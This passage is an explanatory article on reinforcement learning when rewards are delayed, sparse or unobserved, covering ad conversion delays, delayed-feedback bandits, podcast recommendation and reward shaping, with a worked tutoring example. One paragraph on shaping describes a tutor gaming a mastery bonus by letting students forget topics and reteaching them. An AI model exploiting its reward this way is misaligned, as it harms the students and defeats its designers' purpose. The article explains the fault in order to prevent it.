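# Rewarding and evaluating policies whose outcomes are delayed or never observed

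## What goes wrong when an outcome arrives late or is never seen?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the choices that earned higher rewards. This suits games, where anyone can read the score, much better than medicine, teaching or advice. A patient's survival takes years to establish, a subscriber may cancel months after the recommendations that bored her, and someone who acted on bad advice may never find out that it was bad. Yet the people training the program have to reward it now, and the people running it have to decide whether a replacement would do better, usually before the relevant results exist.

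### States, policies and returns

A *state* is the situation at the moment of choice, such as the position on a chessboard or a student's record so far. An *action* is one of the options available in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. For example, a policy might give a stuck student a hint with probability 0.8. After each action, the state changes and the environment produces a *reward*, a number representing how good that step was. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a game or a school term, and the *horizon* is the number of decisions over which the rewards count.

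The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, usually with later rewards marked down. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ (gamma) for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The return is then

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1}$$

In the right-hand form, today's return is today's reward plus tomorrow's return, slightly reduced. The *value* of a state is the expected return from following a policy from that state, and the value of a policy is its expected return over the situations it meets.

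As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the discount factor $\gamma$ keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end (provided that the rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1), and it amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of stopping at the next step. The choice of $\gamma$ strongly affects how much late outcomes count. Suppose that a program makes one decision a week and the exam comes ten decisions later. An exam pass then counts for 0.60 of its full value today with $\gamma = 0.95$, and for 0.35 with $\gamma = 0.9$. A designer who picks 0.9 for computational convenience has cut the exam's weight by about two thirds, whether or not anyone at the school thinks that later exams matter less.

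### Sparse, delayed, missing, invisible

The textbook account assumes that the reward arrives as soon as the action ends. This assumption can fail in four common ways, which cause different kinds of problems.

Chess is the standard example of a *sparse* reward, one that is zero at nearly every step. In McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026), the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, given at the end of the game. The player sees the result as soon as the game ends, but that single number is the only feedback on all the moves, so a player who lost by blundering on move 12 receives the same −1 as one who lost by blundering on move 35.

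A *delayed* reward arrives eventually, but the program has to keep acting in the meantime. Online advertising has the best-documented delays. A system chooses an ad in a fraction of a second, while the person who sees it may take weeks to buy. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) cites an earlier analysis of data from the advertising company Criteo, in which only 35% of conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) came within the first hour, and about 13% were traced to ads more than two weeks old. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) also reports long delays in a Criteo dataset that stops at twelve days, with 18.7% of conversions coming between the fourth and eighth day and another 12.6% after that.

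An analyst who checks after an hour therefore sees about a third of the eventual conversions and can easily count everyone who hasn't converted yet as a refusal. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) points out that no record is ever strictly a refusal, since a conversion can still happen at any later time. The newest actions are at the greatest disadvantage, because an ad launched this morning is compared with one whose audience has had a month to decide.

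Sometimes the outcome is available for only some cases. An outcome is *censored* if it has not occurred when observation stops but still may. When a clinical trial closes, for example, we know only that a surviving patient lived at least that long. An outcome is *missing* if it occurred but nobody recorded it, as when a viewer enjoys a film and never rates it. In both situations, the recorded cases may not resemble the rest. Suppose 60 of 100 students pass an exam, and everyone who passed reports the result but only half of those who failed do. The reported pass rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and collecting more reports would not bring it closer to the true 60% if students kept reporting at the same rates.

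The problem is worst when the reward is never observed. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at one end and a large coin at the other. The program can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button. The program then collects a reward that it cannot see but that still counts in full. This leaves open how the program could learn that policy without ever pressing the button.

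The same thing happens when people give the rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves. The task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the rewards have stopped. Schools have this problem permanently. A large part of the reason for teaching algebra is so that students can still use it at thirty, but hardly any school finds out whether they can.

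Parisi and colleagues distinguish invisible rewards from sparse ones. When a program sees a reward of zero, it learns that the step earned nothing. When the reward is invisible, it gets no information about what the step earned. A designer who stores these missing rewards as zeros therefore teaches the program that every unobserved action is worthless. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) also distinguishes invisible rewards from poorly observed states, since a program can know its exact state without seeing its reward.

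The literature uses "delayed" inconsistently. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) applies it to rewards that come only at the end of an episode, which would include the chess score, and uses "sparse" for rewards that come neither immediately nor at the end. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) measures delay as the number of steps between an event and its observation, and treats missing observations as a separate problem. The second convention is more useful because waiting resolves a delay in observation but doesn't show how much each of forty moves contributed to a single score.

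Practical problems tend to mix these troubles. Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, collect seven:

| Setting | Reward that counts | Why it is only partly seen |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming platform | Explicit rating | Multi-stage, missing |
| Online shop | Purchase | Multi-stage, delayed |
| Ad placement | Product purchase | Missing, delayed |
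| Clinical trial | Long-term health | Censored |
| Financial investment | Long-term return | Delayed |
| Subscription platform | User retention | Delayed |
| Remedial teaching | Academic performance | Delayed |

"Multi-stage" means that the reward can only follow some earlier step. For example, a shop learns whether a customer would buy a product only if she saw it and clicked on it. Delay appears in five of the seven rows. Takehi and colleagues describe purchases that take weeks to register, though in the Criteo figures only the slowest buyers take that long.

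Their mathematical model attaches a marker $o$ to every record, equal to 1 if the reward is visible and 0 if it is not, in which case the reward is recorded as "N/A". The model assumes that there is some chance of seeing the reward in every situation, so it doesn't cover cases where the reward is never observed. It also assumes that this chance may depend on the situation but not on the reward itself, which excludes viewers who rate only the films they loved. Much real rating data probably violates the second assumption.

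### A tutoring program with the wrong reward

The damage is easy to compute in a small invented example. When students get stuck on their weekly exercises, a tutoring program gives them either a hint or a full solution. They take a quiz at the end of the week and an exam at the end of term, and the exam is what the school cares about.

After a hint, half of the students pass the quiz. Of those who pass it, 80% pass the exam, and of those who fail it, 40% do. The exam pass rate after a hint is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. After a full solution, 80% of students pass the quiz, but only 50% of those who pass it also pass the exam, and of those who fail it, 20% do. The exam pass rate after a full solution is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 44%.

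The school's existing records come from the *logging policy*, which gave hints 80% of the time. A proposed *new policy* would give hints only 20% of the time.

| | Pass the quiz | Pass the exam, among those who passed the quiz | Pass the exam, among those who failed the quiz | Pass the exam, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Full solution | 80% | 50% | 20% | 44% |
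| Logging policy (80% hints) | 56% | 71.4% | 38.2% | 56.8% |
| New policy (20% hints) | 74% | 54.1% | 27.7% | 47.2% |

The new policy raises the quiz pass rate by 18 percentage points but lowers the exam pass rate by 9.6. A school that rewarded policies for quiz passes would adopt it, and the decision would look sensible.

If $p$ is the probability of a hint, the quiz pass rate is $0.80 - 0.30p$ and the exam pass rate is $0.44 + 0.16p$. Giving fewer hints raises the quiz pass rate but lowers the exam pass rate, so a program that learns from quiz results will drift towards giving no hints, which is the worst available policy for the exam.

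Rewarding both outcomes does not obviously help. If the designer gives one point for a quiz pass and one for an exam pass, a hint earns 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10 points on average and a full solution earns 0.80 + 0.44 = 1.24, so the full solution still scores higher. An exam pass has to be worth nearly 1.9 times as much as a quiz pass before the hint scores higher. With a weekly discount factor of 0.95 and ten weeks between the quiz and the exam, that ratio rises to about 3.1.

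This mistake is hard to catch because the quiz does predict the exam. In the school's records, 71% of the students who passed the quiz passed the exam, compared with 38% of those who failed the quiz, and the same pattern holds within each row of the table. But students who passed the quiz after a full solution were less likely to pass the exam than those who passed it after a hint, presumably because some of them were repeating a method they had just read. An early signal like the quiz can safely replace the late outcome only if, once the signal is known, also knowing the action would not help predict that outcome. The quiz does not meet this condition, which statisticians call surrogacy.

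The exam result can take any of the four forms above. It is a sparse reward because it comes only after ten weeks of choices, and a delayed one because it doesn't arrive until March. It is missing for a student who changes schools. If the examination board never shares its results with the company that built the tutor, the reward does not exist for the company.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students either no AI help or one of two tutors built on the language model GPT-4. The first tutor, a plain chat interface, raised grades on practice problems by 48%, but when the students then worked without it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had received no AI help. The second tutor, which was instructed to give hints and withhold answers, raised practice grades by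 127% and did little or no harm afterwards. Students who had used the plain interface did not think that they had learned less.

These results only partly match the invented numbers. Students with the hint-giving tutor also scored higher in practice, so practice grades would have ranked the two tutors correctly, but they would have misled the school about whether the plain chatbot was better than no tutor. The hint-giving tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes in its prompt, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hints. The exam took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so we don't know what would have happened by June.

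*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction among adults working on fractions. Its second experiment had 585 participants after exclusions, and again the test followed within minutes. People who had used an AI assistant solved 71% of the problems after it was taken away, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. Among those who had used it, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and people who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap between these two groups may reflect the kind of person who asks for answers, although both had done about equally well on a pretest.

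So the school has to choose a reward and make a forecast. Exam results are the right reward to train on but arrive late and in small numbers, while quiz results are plentiful but misleading. In statistical terms, as Takehi and colleagues describe the dilemma, learning from the few visible target rewards gives noisy estimates, and learning from the abundant substitutes gives biased ones. The school also has to forecast the 47.2% figure, which nobody would know in a real school. All the records come from a policy that mostly gave hints. Running the new policy for a term would reveal the answer, but about 96 fewer students per thousand would pass the exam. The alternative is to estimate the figure from the old records, which is called off-policy evaluation.

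## How can a system learn while outcomes are still on their way?

An online shop that makes thousands of decisions a day can't stop and wait for the outcome of each one. Some customers who haven't bought yet will buy next month, so counting everyone who hasn't bought as having refused favours whichever option produces sales fastest.

### Why the faster offer looks better

Suppose a shop sends each new customer one of two offers. Offer A eventually wins 10% of customers, with a mean delay of 30 days. Offer B wins only 8%, with a mean delay of 10 days. Both delays are exponential, which means that a customer who is going to respond has the same chance of doing so each day, however long she has already taken. If $p$ is the eventual response rate and $\mu$ the mean delay, the share of customers who have responded after $t$ days is

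$$p\,(1 - e^{-t/\mu})$$

| Days since the offer | Responded to A | Responded to B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| 60 | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| 90 | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Eventually | 10% | 8% |

After ten days, the worse offer looks nearly twice as good as the better one, and it stays ahead until day 47. Increasing the sample to a million customers would narrow the error bar on day ten, but the worse offer would still look better.

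Pooling customers who received their offers at different times makes things worse. If the shop sends out both offers at a steady rate and divides all the responses since launch by all the customers since launch, the newest customers keep A's measured rate down for much longer, and A takes the lead only around day 106. If an automated system acts on these figures and shifts customers towards one offer, that offer gains many new recipients who haven't had time to respond, so its measured rate drops.

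### Waiting, or training now and correcting later

The simplest remedy is a fixed waiting window. The shop holds back each record until the customer has had, say, 30 days to respond, then labels it a success or a failure. Every customer gets the same amount of time, so new campaigns are no longer at a disadvantage to old ones. But the comparison still favors offers that customers respond to quickly. With a 30-day window, the shop would choose B, and it would need a window of about 90 days to get within half a percentage point of A's true rate.

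While it waits for outcomes, the system learns nothing from its most recent decisions. At launch it has no outcomes to learn from at all, which *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) treats as a one-time "cold-start blind period". Old data can also be wrong, because campaigns and audiences change. At Twitter, even a five-minute delay in updating the model could badly hurt its performance, according to *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*. A shorter waiting window keeps the model more up to date but mislabels more slow responders.

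Twitter's engineers therefore tried not waiting. Their system trained on every ad display immediately, as a failure, and if the user later clicked, it trained on the same display again as a success. This leaves too many failures in the training data. To correct for them, the system multiplies each record's influence by

$$w(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{b(x,y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the true frequency of outcome $y$ for a user and ad with features $x$, and $b(x,y)$ is its frequency in the training stream. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 customers eventually respond. The stream then contains 1,000 failures and 100 successes, so successes make up 9.1% of it instead of 10%. Giving each success a weight of 1.1 and each failure a weight of 0.99 restores the right proportions. The weights depend on the response rate that the system is trying to learn, so it has to use an estimate.

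The best of these corrections reduced prediction error on 668 million of Twitter's records by about 3% compared with earlier methods. In live tests, the corrected models earned 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests than a model trained with no correction, but that is a weak baseline, since few teams that knew about the problem would leave it uncorrected. The delays were also short, between a minute and a day.

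This reweighting fixes the duplicate records, but it can't make up for responses that haven't arrived yet. On the tenth day of a steady campaign, only 28 responses come in from earlier recipients of offer A for every 1,000 new customers who receive it, so the corrected estimate is still 2.8% and B still looks better. Ranking the offers correctly this early requires some knowledge of how long responses take.

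### Modelling whether and when

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) proposed fitting two models together, one for whether a customer will ever convert and one for how long the conversion takes. Write $p$ for the probability that a customer eventually converts and $\lambda$ for the daily rate at which future converters do so, so that the mean delay is $1/\lambda$. Both can depend on the customer and the ad. The probability density of a conversion after $d$ days is

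$$p\,\lambda e^{-\lambda d}$$

A customer who has been silent for $a$ days will either never convert or convert later. The probability of her silence so far is

$$(1-p) + p\,e^{-\lambda a}$$

Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make the whole set of records most probable. In practice, the computer maximises the logarithm of that probability:

$$\log L = \sum_{\text{converted}} \left[\log p_i + \log \lambda_i - \lambda_i d_i\right] + \sum_{\text{silent}} \log\left[1 - p_i + p_i e^{-\lambda_i a_i}\right]$$

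The second sum accounts for the delay. For a customer who has just received the offer, $a$ is 0 and the term is $\log 1 = 0$, so her silence has no influence. As the weeks pass, the term approaches $\log(1-p)$, the value an ordinary model would use for a definite refusal.

The same quantities give the probability that a silent customer will still convert:

$$\frac{p\,e^{-\lambda a}}{1-p+p\,e^{-\lambda a}}$$

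After ten days of silence, this probability is 7.4% for offer A and 3.1% for offer B. Of the 1,000 customers who received A, 28 have responded, and the model predicts that another 72 will, for a total of 100. For B, 51 have responded and the model predicts another 29, for a total of 80. The estimates on day ten now correctly rank A above B.

That calculation used the true values of $p$ and $\lambda$, which the shop doesn't have. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) estimates them by expectation-maximisation. The computer starts from a guess, calculates each silent customer's probability of converting, and refits both models, counting each probability as a fraction of a conversion. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

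However, ten days of data on a new offer may not be enough to give useful estimates of both its eventual response rate and its mean delay. An offer that eventually won 20% of customers with a mean delay of 65 days would show the same 2.8% response rate after ten days as offer A. Only the timing would differ, with 52% of those responses arriving in the first five days, compared with 54% for offer A. Telling the two offers apart with any confidence would take well over a thousand responses, and ten days would provide only 28. In practice, the model's delay estimates have to come from older, similar ads, so its forecasts are unreliable for an ad that resembles nothing in the records.

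The joint model is also slow to fit. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, proposed the shortcut of fitting an ordinary model that counts silence as refusal, then correcting for the conversions it must have missed. When all customers have had the same time to respond, the correction is a single division. By day ten, 28.3% of A's eventual responders should have responded, so dividing A's observed response rate of 2.8% by 28.3% gives an eventual rate of 10%. For B, 5.1% divided by 63.2% gives 8%.

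Division also magnifies the noise. With 1,000 customers per offer, the standard errors after correction are about 18 responses for A and 11 for B, so the estimated gap between the offers is 20 responses with a standard error of about 21. The shop would still pick the wrong offer nearly 20% of the time, compared with about 6% if it waited for all the outcomes.

Takehi and colleagues also divide by the chance of seeing the reward, but assume this chance is the same for every action. That assumption fails here, because by day ten the shop has seen 28% of A's eventual responses and 63% of B's. Dividing both counts by the same number would leave B's count higher.

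#### When delays are not exponential

The exponential curve is convenient but often wrong. If it is set so that 35% of conversions come within an hour, as in the Criteo data, its mean delay is 2.3 hours and it predicts almost no conversions after two weeks. About 13% of the Criteo conversions actually came after that point. A system using this curve would conclude within a day that nearly every customer who hadn't yet converted never would. Letting the rate vary between customers helps only to the extent that their recorded features predict who will convert slowly.

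Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until a death or a mechanical failure, offers more flexible curves. It describes a delay by its *hazard* $h(t)$, the rate at which the event happens at time $t$ among the cases where it hasn't happened yet. The probability that the event still hasn't happened by time $t$ is then

$$s(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

An exponential delay has a constant hazard, but Yoshikawa and Imai let the hazard rise and fall to fit the data. They build it by adding up smooth bumps centred at evenly spaced times, with heights that depend on the ad and the user. They still model separately whether the customer will convert at all, because ordinary survival models assume that everyone eventually converts. On real advertising data, their model predicted conversions better than the exponential version.

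Safari and colleagues point out that all these models also need conversions to be permanent and conversion rates to hold steady. A shop where customers return many purchases violates the first condition, and a shop in December probably violates the second.

### How much delay costs

So far the shop has only been estimating response rates. It also has to keep choosing offers while the estimates are poor. A *multi-armed bandit* is the standard model of this problem. At each round, the learner picks one of several options and sees a reward only for the option it picked. Its performance is measured by *regret*, the total reward of the best single option minus the total reward that the learner collected:

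$$R_n = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a_t)$$

where $r_t(a)$ is the reward that option $a$ would give at round $t$, and $a_t$ is the option the learner chose. Each customer who receives B instead of A costs the shop 0.02 responses on average, so a system that sends B to 1,000 customers has an expected regret of 20.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that the effect of delay depends on where the rewards come from. In a *stochastic* problem, each option's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and delay adds to the regret:

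$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G_i^*]$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how far option $i$ falls short of the best option, and $G_i^*$ is the largest number of results for option $i$ outstanding at any one time. If the shop never has more than 3,000 results outstanding for B, it loses at most 0.02 × 3,000 = 60 responses to delay, however long it runs.

In an *adversarial* problem, the rewards may follow any sequence at all, including one that a competitor chooses, and delay multiplies the bound on regret. If an algorithm's regret without delay is at most $f(n)$, and $G^*$ is the largest number of results outstanding across all the options, then the bound becomes

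$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le (\mathbb{E}[G^*]+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[G^*]+1}\right)$$

For many such problems, $f(n)$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so the multiplier is $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[G^*]+1}$. With 99 results outstanding, the bound is ten times as large, and with 3,000 it is about 55 times as large.

The difference comes from how informative an old result is. In the stochastic case, an old result for an option is as informative as a new one. Joulani and colleagues therefore keep a queue of results for each option and feed them to an ordinary bandit algorithm whenever it selects that option. If the queue is empty, the system keeps choosing the option until a result arrives, and these extra choices are the only harm the delay does. In the adversarial case, a result is informative only about the round in which the choice was made. Their method for this case runs many copies of the ordinary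 algorithm, and each copy makes its next choice only after receiving the result of its last one. With 99 results outstanding, there are 100 copies, and each learns from about 1% of the rounds.

These are upper bounds, and the paper gave matching lower bounds only for problems where the learner sees the reward of every option. The stochastic result also requires the delay to be independent of the outcome. Purchases violate this condition because the shop records a purchase as soon as the customer buys, but records a non-purchase only when the waiting window closes. A queue that took results in order of arrival would contain only purchases for the first few weeks. The shop can restore the condition by holding every result until the window closes, but then it has far more results outstanding.

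In the tutoring program from the first section, the delay is the same for every student because they all sit the exam together. But with 1,000 students and no results until the end of term, the additive penalty could be as large as 0.16 × 1,000 = 160 exam passes. A bandit algorithm that relies only on exam results can't learn anything in the first term.

#### Conversions that nobody can attribute

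Some results are never observed. An advertiser can usually match a purchase to an ad for only a limited time, so a customer who buys later is permanently recorded as not having bought. Vernade and colleagues analysed this case in their 2017 paper on bandits with delayed conversions. They assume that the advertiser already knows the delay distribution, perhaps from past campaigns, and has to learn only the conversion rates. Their algorithms count each past display of an ad as a fraction, equal to the share of eventual conversions that should be visible after that much time. A customer who received offer A ten days ago counts as 0.28 of a customer. If the shop can match purchases for only 30 days, she never counts as more than 0.63.

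The correction depends on that known delay distribution. Without the correction, a shop with a 30-day limit will measure 6.3% for A and 7.6% for B however long it runs, and it will grow more confident in the wrong answer. Using a single delay curve for both offers would scale both figures by the same factor and preserve the mistake. The shop can't find the late purchases in its own records either, because those are the ones it fails to match.

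#### Delay when several systems learn at once

More recent theory covers groups of learners whose rewards depend on one another's choices, such as competing bidders. With a delay of $m$ rounds, each learner responds to what its rivals were doing $m$ rounds ago. In *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025), each learner compensates by counting its latest visible reward $m+1$ extra times, once for each missing round and once for the round to come. Each learner's regret bound is still larger for longer delays, but with a well-chosen step size it grows only as the fourth root of the number of rounds, compared with the square root in a typical adversarial problem. This result depends on all the learners using the same method, and real competitors may not.

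### Updating a forecast as partial results come in

Many delayed outcomes build up gradually, although the theory above treats them as absent until the day they arrive. If the goal is for someone to listen to a podcast regularly over two months, seeing them come back on six of the first eight days already provides a good deal of information about the outcome.

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) used this in a system for recommending new podcasts on Spotify. The reward is the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 59 days after discovering it. The system records each listener as a string of 59 zeros and ones, which arrives one day at a time. It assumes that each show has an average daily pattern drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and that listeners vary around their show's pattern with covariance $V$. It estimates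 $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ from older shows whose 59 days are complete.

When the system has seen the first $\ell$ days of a new listener's record $z$, it updates its belief about the show's whole pattern:

$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma_{\cdot\ell}\,(\Sigma_{\ell\ell} + V_{\ell\ell})^{-1}(z_\ell - \mu_\ell)$$

The last bracket is the difference between what the listener did and what the system predicted. The subscript $\ell$ restricts each quantity to the days seen so far, and $\Sigma_{\cdot\ell}$ holds the covariances between those days and all 59 days. The matrices convert this difference into a revised forecast for the later days, and summing the revised pattern gives the forecast total.

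Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Suppose that older shows averaged 1.5 active days in the first eight and 3.6 over the whole period. Across shows, the eight-day averages have a variance of 0.16 and a covariance of 0.48 with the totals, and individual listeners vary around their show's eight-day average with a variance of 2.4. If $M$ listeners to a new show average 1.9 active days in their first eight, the forecast total is

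$$3.6 + \frac{0.48}{0.16 + 2.4/M}\,(1.9-1.5)$$

Ten listeners move the forecast to 4.1 days, and a hundred move it to 4.6. If the totals have a standard deviation of 1.7 across shows, ten listeners reduce the uncertainty about this show to 1.5, and a hundred reduce it to 1.3. Adding more listeners on day eight could not bring it below 1.2, because the remaining uncertainty is about what happens later.

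The system chooses a show by Thompson sampling. For each show, it draws one plausible total at random from its current forecast, then recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows with uncertain forecasts sometimes get high draws, so the system tries them, and it soon stops recommending shows that are clearly poor.

The data covered 8.77 million listener records from 2021 and 2022, with 200 shows for estimating the model and 200 later ones for testing it. With enough listeners, eight days of activity accounted for half of the variance in the shows' average totals, and a month accounted for 95%. The team simulated 180 days of recommendations and compared four versions of the system. The version that waited for complete results had none to guide its choices for the first 60 days. The version that looked only at whether listeners came back on the second day did about as well as the new method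 for roughly a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on a few mediocre shows. The new method came closest to the performance of a hypothetical system that saw all 59 days of activity immediately. It also beat the two realistic alternatives when the team replaced one of 60 shows every day, which is closer to how a real catalogue changes.

Those were simulations on recorded data, and they left out whether people would click on the recommendation. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) added a live test at Spotify in a second paper, also titled *Impatient Bandits*. A recommender that used partial results did significantly better than one that did not, and Spotify now uses the idea in production. The paper also gives a regret bound that improves with the "value of progressive feedback", which is the mutual information between the partial results and the eventual rewards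 (roughly, how much the partial results reduce uncertainty about the rewards). If the partial results carry no information, the bound is the ordinary one for delayed feedback. Wu and Wager (2022) had applied a similar idea to survival times, where each further month that a patient lives is already evidence about the treatment.

The method depends on new shows developing as older ones did. A series that released all its episodes in one week would probably get a forecast that was much too high. But the early days are part of the reward itself, so the mistake would be clear from the true totals within two months. A school that forecasts exam results from quizzes is using a different measurement from the exam, so it also needs the surrogacy assumption.

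## How is one late reward divided among the decisions that led to it?

By the time the exam results come out in March, the tutoring program has made ten weekly choices for each student, and it receives one number per student for all ten. A model of the delay no longer helps, because the results have already arrived. The program has to work out how much each choice contributed to the result, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

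### Whole returns and next estimates

The most direct approach is *Monte Carlo* estimation. To estimate the value of a hint in week three, the program averages the exam results of all the students who got a hint that week. If it chose between hints and solutions at random, this average becomes accurate with enough students. But each result also reflects the other nine choices, the student's ability and luck in which questions were on the exam. Suppose the 16-point advantage of hints builds up equally over the ten weeks, so that each hint is worth 1.6 percentage points. To measure that gap with a standard error half its size, the program needs nearly 8,000 students who got a hint that week and as many who got a solution.

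*Temporal-difference learning* doesn't wait for the end of the episode. It keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the value of every state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the old state $s$ towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the new state $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, compare the two methods by splitting the variance of the return into parts. Write $q(s,a)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $G'$ for the return from the next step onwards. Then

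$$\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s,a] = \mathrm{Var}[r] + \gamma^2\left(\mathrm{Var}[q(s',a')] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}[G' \mid s',a']\big]\right)$$

A Monte Carlo estimate contains all three terms. A temporal-difference update lacks the last one because it replaces the rest of the episode with a fixed estimate. In the tutoring example, the exam result after a hint has a variance of 0.24. The quiz accounts for 0.04 of this, since it moves the student's chance of passing the exam to either 0.8 or 0.4. Everything after the quiz accounts for the other 0.20. An update that uses the correct chance of passing after the quiz, instead of the exam result, therefore has one sixth of the variance.

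The program still has to learn those quiz estimates from exam results, so it needs less data only if students who reached the same quiz result by different routes share an estimate. But sharing can also make the estimates misleading. Suppose the program's description of a student after the quiz includes her quiz result but not the kind of help she had. In the school's records, the overall exam pass rate is 71.4% after a quiz pass and 38.2% after a quiz fail. From these rates, the program estimates an exam pass rate of 0.5 × 0.714 + 0.5 × 0.382 = 54.8% for a hint and 0.8 × 0.714 + 0.2 × 0.382 = 64.8% for a full solution. The true rates are 60% and 44%, so the program would wrongly choose full solutions, and more data would not correct the error.

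Temporal-difference learning is also slow when the reward is late. If every estimate starts at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the first episode changes only the estimate for the last decision. The second episode passes a fraction of that change to the estimate for the decision before it. With ten decisions and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the first decision doesn't change until the tenth episode, and then by only one ten-billionth of the reward. If every episode follows the same ten steps and ends in the same reward, the estimate for the last decision is halfway to its true value after 7 episodes, and the estimate for the first decision after nearly 100. Until then, the early estimates are biased towards their starting values. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay when random events and exploration make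 episodes differ.

A common improvement is an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent states that lets a reward update all of them at once. But the record fades by a constant factor at each step, usually 0.9, so a decision ten steps back gets 35% of the full update and one a hundred steps back gets less than 0.003%.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

If the real reward comes too late, a designer can add earlier bonuses. But a bonus can change which policy scores best, as the extra point for a quiz pass did in the first section. A policy may also be able to earn the same bonus over and over. For example, if a tutor earns a bonus whenever a student's mastery score rises and loses nothing when it falls, the tutor can collect bonuses indefinitely by letting students forget a topic and teaching it again.

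Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults of this kind to bonuses that lacked a particular form. In the safe form, the designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, to every state. The added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

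$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots + \left[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\right]$$

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The program is in $s_0$ before it acts, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

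To reward quizzes safely, the school can set the potential to 1 just after a quiz pass and to 0 everywhere else. With no discounting, the program gains a point when the student passes the quiz and loses it at the next step. The totals return to 0.60 for a hint and 0.44 for a solution. The mastery bonus becomes harmless in the same way, because the program loses a point when the student forgets and only gets that point back when the student relearns.

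*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that the form is necessary if the designer knows nothing about the environment, because any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Other changes may be safe in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

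Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it may not help the program find that policy sooner. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these added rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no added rewards but takes its initial estimates from the potential. Shaping is thus a starting guess, and a bad guess slows learning. The quiz potential would steer the tutor towards full solutions until enough exam results had corrected its estimates.

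The best guess is the true value of each state. In the tutoring example, the potential would be 0.568 at the start, 0.6 after a hint, 0.8 after a hint and a quiz pass, and 0 once the exam is over. If a student gets a hint and passes both tests, the rewards are 0.6 − 0.568 = 0.032 for the hint, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for the quiz and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the exam. The reward for a full solution is 0.44 − 0.568 = −0.128. Both the hint and the full solution are rewarded as soon as the tutor gives them, so the program could compare them without waiting for the exam, but it would need the true values first.

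### Paying for changes in the forecast

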